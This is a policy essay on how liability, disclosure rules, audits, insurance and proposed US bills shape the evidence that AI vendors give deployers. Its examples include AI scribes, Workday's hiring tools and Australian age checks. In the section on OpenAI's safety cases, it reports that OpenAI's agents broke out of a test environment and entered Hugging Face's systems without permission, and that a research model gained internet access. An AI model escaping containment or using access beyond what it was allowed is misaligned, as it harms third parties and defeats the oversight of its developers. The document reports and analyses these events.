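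Grossman suggested that sellers who find quality too expensive to prove could instead promise to pay if the product fails. Suppose one scribe causes a $50,000 injury once in 10,000 consultations and another once in 1,000. Full cover costs the first vendor $5 per consultation and the second $50. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller offering less than full cover is trying to mislead them about quality. The liability caps in vendors' standard terms would then suggest poor quality. However, the model assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure. A clinic whose doctors stop reading their notes makes an injury much more likely, so even the vendor of an excellent scribe has an honest reason to limit what it will pay.

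### How disclosure duties can discourage testing

If buyers can't interpret silence, lawmakers could require vendors to publish whatever they know. Polinsky and Shavell found that such a requirement reduces the incentive to find out. The vendor in the earlier example, which receives half of the clinics' gain, expects to lose $2 million if it commissions the audit and has to publish the result. If it may hide a bad result, and the clinics assume it never tested, it avoids the $7.5 million expected cost of bad news, so it expects to make $5.5 million and commissions the audit.

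A disclosure duty also makes it safer for vendors not to test, because buyers can then take silence to mean that the vendor has no results. Without the duty, buyers suspect an untested vendor of hiding something.

A duty to disclose gives buyers everything vendors know, but vendors who may stay silent run more tests and publish more good news, so neither rule is always better. Polinsky and Shavell could not find simple conditions that determine which effect is larger. Hiding bad news is particularly harmful with AI tools because deployers could often act on it if they knew. For example, a clinic that knew its AI scribe confused similar drug names could have a nurse check every prescription.

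The most direct solution is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American rules required mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic. A rule requiring AI scribe vendors to test their products on consultations in English would similarly miss errors that interpreters introduce. Bommasani and colleagues favour outside assessment alongside transparency because developers can disclose only what they know.

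Negligence law can discourage vendors from testing even when they have no duty to disclose the results. If a test finds a fault and the vendor does not fix it, an injured patient can use the result to show that the vendor knew about the fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports that this has happened in cyber insurance. Similarly, a clinic that deploys an AI scribe may prefer not to log the scribe's errors if the log could later appear in court.

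Ignorance is a much worse strategy if courts ask what ordinary checks would have revealed, as in the Australian Clinical Labs case. But it is difficult to decide which checks count as ordinary when hardly anyone in the industry carries them out.

### When no vendor supplies the evidence

If no vendor of AI scribes offers results that others can check, a clinic could argue that it acted reasonably because no clinic has such results. If courts agree, clinics can win without checkable results, so they won't pay for them and vendors won't produce them. The next clinic can then truthfully make the same argument.

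An American appeal court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints. In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio, because the captains' own sets were broken and the owner had not provided any. Other captains had received that morning's forecast and taken shelter on the way. The evening forecast was worse, and one of the two tug captains said he would have sought shelter if he had heard it.

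Although only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of these tugs liable for lacking them. He reasoned that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He also held the barges' owner liable. It claimed to have used due diligence in keeping the barges seaworthy, but Hand found that its inspections of their pumps had been "perfunctory".

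The comparison with AI is limited because radios were cheap, fairly reliable and on sale, whereas a clinic cannot buy a test report that does not exist. The case is most useful against a clinic that skipped a precaution it could have taken alone, such as comparing 200 of the scribe's notes with recordings. Other clinics' failure to do this would be a poor excuse. The case would also count against a clinic that chose a vendor that disclosed no results when a comparable one offered results that could be checked.

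A later case shows how the standard can rise. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly hurt in 1976 when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. Since at least 1965, New York landlords had customarily used safety glass or plastic when they installed or replaced such doors. The state's highest court said that a practice need not be universal to be evidence of what care requires, and that following a common practice does not prove care. A jury could decide whether the modest cost and ready availability of safety glass had made the old door unreasonable. The court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have heard about a statute that did not cover existing doors. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a clinic that reasonably bought a scribe in 2024 may need to reconsider that choice once better-tested products are available.

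The strongest reply to a clinic that says it had no choice is that it could have declined to use the scribe. If it had no evidence of how the scribe performed in consultations with interpreters, its doctors could have written those notes themselves. This reply works well when the old method is safe and affordable, but it is weaker for a tool that finds cancers doctors miss, because refusing to use the tool could also harm patients and might itself be negligent.

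A court can break the circle without blaming a clinic for lacking a report that nobody sells, by asking what the clinic did instead, such as running its own test, checking the notes more closely or limiting where it used the scribe. These substitutes cost money. If a clinic has to spend $30,000 a year on extra checking, it should be willing to pay a vendor almost that much for evidence that makes the checking unnecessary. Across 500 such clinics, the first vendor to provide that evidence could earn up to $15 million a year.

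### Who should bear the liability

The standard economic view is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several companies can each reduce it, those that face no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. This is a good argument for making both deployers and vendors liable, although making only one of them liable also has advantages.

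The best argument for holding deployers liable is that they control how people use the tool. The vendor of an AI scribe cannot make a doctor read the notes or stop a clinic from using the scribe with interpreters. Deployers also know which errors would hurt their patients, so they can ask for relevant tests. But their liability affects the vendor only through the price and terms they can negotiate.

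A low standard for deployers could even make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. In the model, a minimum safety level for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, even if the specialist would have exceeded that minimum without the rule. The developer can do less, knowing that the specialist must still reach the minimum. This cannot happen if the minimum is at least as high as the level the two companies would have reached anyway. Tsoy's model, which treats costs and competition differently, does not show the effect, so the effect is more a possibility than a prediction.

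Direct vendor liability is most attractive for faults that the vendor can fix once for all 500 clinics, or that only the vendor can recognise because they are rare. It also helps when small customers have no bargaining power. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that courts can trace the human decisions behind a system, from its training to its deployment, and divide responsibility accordingly. Hilbert acknowledges that deciding each company's share and proving fault inside an opaque model remain hard. Vendor liability may change less than its supporters hope. When Tsoy made the provider liable for accidents, the results were similar, because a liable provider can recover the cost through higher fees.

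If vendors are liable only for negligence, they still have an incentive to hide bad results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that takes proper care in making its product pays nothing for the harm that remains. Its customers bear that harm, so they want to know about it, and the company prefers not to tell them.

The main attraction of strict liability for opaque AI is that claimants need not prove fault inside the model. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk they pose to others. Under strict liability, a vendor gains nothing by avoiding knowledge of a fault, because it pays either way. Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules then make no difference, since customers who expect full compensation need not worry about the risk. But if customers can prevent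 some of the harm by taking care, as most deployers can, the vendor wants to warn them even about unfavourable results. The vendor can still warn customers without releasing the test behind the warning, however, and it may be unable to pay for a large number of injuries.

The best argument for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences, is that it removes the penalty for reporting a problem early. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worried that, without protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress information about a danger they can't yet fix.

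The protection's effect on disclosure depends on its scope. If a certificate made any vendor immune from claims, vendors would gain nothing in court from having better evidence than the certificate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against such blanket immunity. A narrower rule could stop a patient's lawyer from using a vendor's prompt report of a fault as an admission of negligence, while still letting the patient prove the fault by other means and claim for the injury. This would give the vendor less reason to hide the fault without weakening its reason to fix it.

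## How vendors have responded to legal pressure

AI vendors have tended to respond to legal pressure by producing documents that satisfy the wording of a rule, or by changing who pays when something goes wrong. They have rarely published evidence that outsiders can check, and they did so mostly when a lawsuit forced them to reveal facts or a government paid for the testing.

### New York City's bias audits

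Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that fines start at $500, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that they can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

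The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it recommends 40 of 200 men (20%) and 24 of 150 women (16%), the women's "impact ratio" is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although that figure could help an applicant who sues under discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for disclosures under the law and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit, but the students could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves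 whether they are covered. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be hiding a bad result. Applicants can't tell which, so a missing report does not count against the employer in the way economic theory predicts.

The city had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper expects it to become stricter (*Critical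 audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). DiNapoli said the agency had particular trouble when employers had disclosed nothing (statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

The published audits are also limited as evidence. Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means the two groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and they are all men, no woman gets an interview. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how they get access to the tool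 and what evidence they collect, and do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 created a market for audits. The auditing company Eticas built a "lite" version of its main product for the city's rules and offered it for much less than a manual audit, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Three other firms wrote more than half of the published audits, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. One of them is Holistic AI, where Filippi and colleagues worked when they criticised the city's measure.

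The law may not have prompted all of the few audits that appeared. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, publicised an outside audit in January 2021, months before the city council passed the law, while campaigners were attacking the company's use of facial analysis. A published audit is still worth reading for an employer considering the tool, because it contains real numbers from a named auditor, but it will not cover age, which the law does not require auditors to test.

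### Workday and the employers' agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. His is the largest American case against a vendor of hiring software, and age is the main issue.

American employment law mostly regulates employers, so Workday argued that the law did not cover a software company. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. Under that theory, a vendor can be directly liable for discrimination when it does a job that an employer's own staff would traditionally do, such as rejecting unsuitable applicants. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) describes the ruling as the first time a federal court applied the theory to an AI vendor.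 For an employer, this means the vendor may have to defend its own product in court, whatever their contract says about who pays.

The case has not gone to trial. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, including Black job seekers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

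The lawsuit has forced the disclosure of facts that applicants could not otherwise have learned. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the November filings. The plaintiffs are challenging three features: one compares a CV with a job advert, one measures how well an application matches the job, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

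Workday emphasises that last comparison because applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence that the software is fair. Most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so an applicant could have the same experience with a biased tool as with no tool. It would be better to compare the rates at which older and younger applicants progressed at each employer. The plaintiffs cannot easily do this, because the data Workday handed over does not contain ages, and their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections. It may be possible to estimate ages from graduation dates, but a court would have to accept the estimates.

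Three years of litigation have produced a fairly clear account of which features exist and who uses them, but no public measurement of whether they disadvantage anyone. Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That may be true, and it also shows how important it is to record which features an employer had switched on and when.

Employers remain exposed to liability in the meantime. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred them since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers there therefore have a strong reason to ask how a vendor's software treats older applicants before using it.

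### Copyright: protection without much disclosure

Vendors reacted much faster when their customers worried about copyright. Authors, artists and photo agencies began suing AI developers over their training data in late 2022 and 2023, and customers feared that publishing a model's output could bring them into the disputes. In June 2023, Adobe promised to cover business customers of its image generator against copyright claims. Microsoft made a similar promise for its Copilot products that September, Google followed in October and OpenAI in November, and Anthropic added one to its commercial terms soon afterwards.

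These indemnities moved a risk from customers to vendors, who can control it better. A marketing agency cannot tell whether a generated paragraph closely copies a novel its staff have never read. But an indemnity also lets the agency stop asking about the model's training data, and most of the vendors told customers little more about that data than before. Adobe is a partial exception, because it had already said it trained its model mainly on licensed stock images and out-of-copyright works. Training data is still among the subjects developers disclose least about to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

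Under Microsoft's terms, a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud is covered only if it tests whether the product reproduces other people's work, deals with any serious problem, and keeps the test report to show Microsoft if someone sues. This is a sensible precaution, and the report would also help the company show that it took care. But these terms make the deployer give information to the vendor, while a deployer of an opaque model needs information from the vendor.

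Competition explains the timing at least as well as the law does. Large customers were deciding whether to buy generative AI, and once one vendor had offered cover, its rivals had reason to match it. Vendors have offered much less protection against other losses. National Law Review cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% warranted that their products complied with regulations. A vendor can estimate its copyright exposure from a fairly small number of lawsuits, but the cost of misdiagnoses depends on how thousands of hospitals use its product.

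The lawsuits revealed more about training data than the indemnities did. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, and authors could search a list of them. A publisher deciding whether to use Anthropic's models could learn from the judgment, but not from an indemnity, where many of the books had come from.

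### What insurers ask for

Most buyers of AI cannot afford experts to examine a vendor's tests. In theory, an insurer that covers hundreds of clinics can, and it can charge more when the evidence is poor. Suppose an insurer cannot tell whether a vendor's AI scribe will lead to two $100,000 claims a year or ten. It might charge for close to ten. If good test results convince it that two is more likely, the vendor could save up to $800,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of testing.

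Many insurers have started by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, when added to a business's general liability policy, removes cover for injury, damage or defamation arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. National Law Review warns that even without an exclusion, a claim that an algorithm discriminated does not fit easily into cyber, professional or general liability cover.

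An exclusion returns the risk to the company that uses the tool. It rewards better evidence only if the insurer will remove the exclusion for customers that provide such evidence. Insurers may also be excluding AI because they have too few past claims to price the risk, in which case one vendor's test report might not change their minds.

Specialist insurers need evidence because they cover the risks that the exclusions remove. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed vendors' promises about how well their AI will perform. It examines the model and its test data, agrees a level of performance and pays if the model falls below it. Armilla, a Canadian company whose policies are underwritten at Lloyd's of London, also assesses a model before insuring it. Its cover, launched in 2025, applies when the model performs worse than it did in that assessment.

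This kind of cover depends on a baseline. If an insurer measures a scribe's rate of serious errors at 1% and an update raises it to 4%, the clinic or vendor may have a claim, provided somebody has kept measuring it. If the rate was 4% all along, the product has performed as expected and the policy may pay nothing, even though patients suffer the same harm. A clinic should therefore find out what the insurer measured before treating the cover as a sign of quality.

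Another approach ties the insurance to a published standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, created AIUC-1 for AI agents. To meet it, an agent must pass technical tests for problems such as leaking data, giving harmful answers and inventing facts, which outside testers repeat at least every three months. This is closer to a deployer's concerns than a certificate for a management system, because the testers try to make the product fail. But the company benefits when more vendors seek certification, so a buyer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

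Insurers probably see more commercial test evidence than any other outsiders, but they have little reason to share it. A rival insurer could use a published assessment to set its own prices, and the vendor usually supplies its data in confidence. A clinic can ask the vendor to release the insurer's report. Patients and researchers will normally see only an announcement that the product is insured.

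### Testing age checks in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A platform that fails can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Most platforms cannot check ages well by themselves, so many buy the technology from specialist vendors and depend on those vendors' claims about accuracy, much as a clinic does with an AI scribe.

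The government had already set aside A$6.5 million in its May 2024 budget to test those claims, and it chose a British certification body, the Age Check Certification Scheme, to lead the trial. The trial examined more than 60 products from 48 vendors, including software that estimates age from a face, systems that check identity documents, and methods that infer age from how someone uses an account. The testers interviewed the vendors, read their product descriptions and tried the technology on members of the public, including school students.

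The final report, published on 1 September 2025, concluded that age checks can work in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", but found no single method that suits every platform. Age estimates from face scans were least reliable near the age limit. ABC News had reported in June that, in early results, only 85% of estimates of students' ages were within 18 months of the truth, so a scan could easily make a 15-year-old appear to be 17. The report recommended a second check for people near the limit. It also found that the estimates were less accurate for some groups, including Indigenous Australians, and that some vendors were collecting more data than they needed in case the authorities later wanted to trace a user.

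Vendors seldom volunteer findings like that last one. The trial also tested competing products within a single project, so its results are much more useful to a buyer than 48 separate brochures. A platform that ignored the warning about 15-year-olds and relied on a single face scan would now struggle to claim that nobody could have known about the problem.

The law only partly explains why vendors took part in the trial. The government funded the trial six months before Parliament passed the new duty, so vendors did not join because of penalties on their customers. But they knew by then that a large market might open, and taking part was cheap publicity. The lead tester normally certifies age-check products, which gives it expertise but also an interest in the industry's growth.

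Enforcement has revealed less about the technology. In January 2026 the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children affected may be lower, because one child can have several accounts and platforms may have mistaken some adults for children. The figure also doesn't include children whom the checks missed. To estimate how many there are, somebody would have to ask a random sample of under-16s whether they still have accounts.

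In its guidance, the regulator tells platforms not to rely on users simply stating their age and not to make government identity documents the only option, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Each platform therefore has to decide how many 15-year-olds it can let through, and the trial gives it better evidence for that decision than most AI deployers have for theirs.

### OpenAI's safety cases

When a vendor changes its practices soon after a lawsuit, it is not necessarily responding to legal pressure, as OpenAI's adoption of safety cases shows. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews when a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

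In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. On 29 September, a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, but not for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

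The dates suggest that the incidents prompted OpenAI's changes more directly than the lawsuit did. On 18 August, six weeks before the lawsuit, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules and pause some training for two weeks. On 20 September, nine days before the lawsuit, OpenAI began a second pause, this time of training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. By then, the company's own safety staff had ample reason to demand changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which partly meets what the group wants from the court, but it might have done this without being sued because it had just lost control of its agents twice.

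Fear of liability could still have influenced OpenAI, since its lawyers could see without a complaint that Hugging Face had been harmed. California has also required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, and OpenAI's customers and staff had their own reasons to want reassurance. Outsiders cannot separate these causes. A comparison with another developer would help only if that developer had suffered a similar incident without facing a lawsuit.

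For a deployer, the contents of a safety case matter more than OpenAI's motive for writing it. A good safety case states each claim and the evidence for it, so an expert can look for the weakest step, which is hard to do with a long list of test scores. But this works only if the expert can see the evidence. OpenAI's cases also cover frontier risks, such as whether a model could escape its containment, not whether it confuses drug names.

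### Bills that offer protection or add liability

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced on 12 June 2025, is the most explicit attempt to trade legal protection for disclosure. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would give some AI developers immunity from civil liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products at work. To qualify, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, a developer must publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and tell professionals about the model's limitations and the ways it can fail. The developer may omit trade secrets only to a limited extent and must justify the omission.

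The developer would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant type of failure (Particle.news, *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*). Recklessness, fraud or misrepresentation would end the immunity. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) emphasises that the professional would still have to verify the output.

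These conditions would give American doctors more information than most vendors publish now, especially the 30-day rule on failures. But the bill's immunity, which would transfer risk to professionals, depends on what a developer discloses, not on how thoroughly it has tested. Suppose a vendor writes in its model card that it has never tested its scribe with interpreters. The statement is honest and useful, and the vendor could keep its immunity. If the scribe then muddles an interpreted consultation, the patient can sue only the doctor, who cannot recover the loss from the vendor. A competitor that spent $2 million testing interpreted consultations would get the same protection.

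The bill is also narrow. It would not protect a developer whose model refuses loans automatically, because no licensed professional makes the decision, and according to PYMNTS, it would not change liability for self-driving vehicles. It would override state liability rules for the uses it covers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and PolicySoup's overview still lists it there.

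In September 2026 a different group of senators discussed a plan to let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would place on vendors a burden of proof that many reasonable-steps defences now place on deployers. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

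A second effort followed within days. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties argued that makers and users of advanced AI should face civil and criminal liability for attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) still described a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as planned. By that evening, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

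The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds to a gap in the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, who thinks that only the first company whose agents behave this way can claim it did not know they could.

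The bill, as 葉 describes it, contains a similar idea. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is a reasonable-steps test for the vendor itself. Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design, which is harder to prove because it requires showing that the company ignored a risk it knew about. The difference could decide many cases, since a developer that never tested whether its agents could break into other systems might not be reckless but could well be found to have lacked reasonable safeguards.

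But the bill would not make developers show their test results to customers, and it deals only with hacking, so it would not help a bank whose credit tool rejects the wrong applicants. Most Republicans on the subcommittee also stayed closer to President Trump, who wants to hold back on regulation to compete with China. The day before the hearing, the White House announced a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding", in which AI executives accepted "layers of controls and audits".

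Other proposals would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft with a similar aim on 7 October. Such claims could bring out more facts in court, as the cases against Workday and Anthropic did, but slowly and only where somebody can afford to sue.

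A House bill from July 2026, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, addresses the problem more directly. It would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. New York's experience suggests that the bill's effect would depend heavily on who decides which companies are covered and what the auditor has to measure. A smaller company that builds a scribe on a frontier developer's model would probably fall outside the bill.
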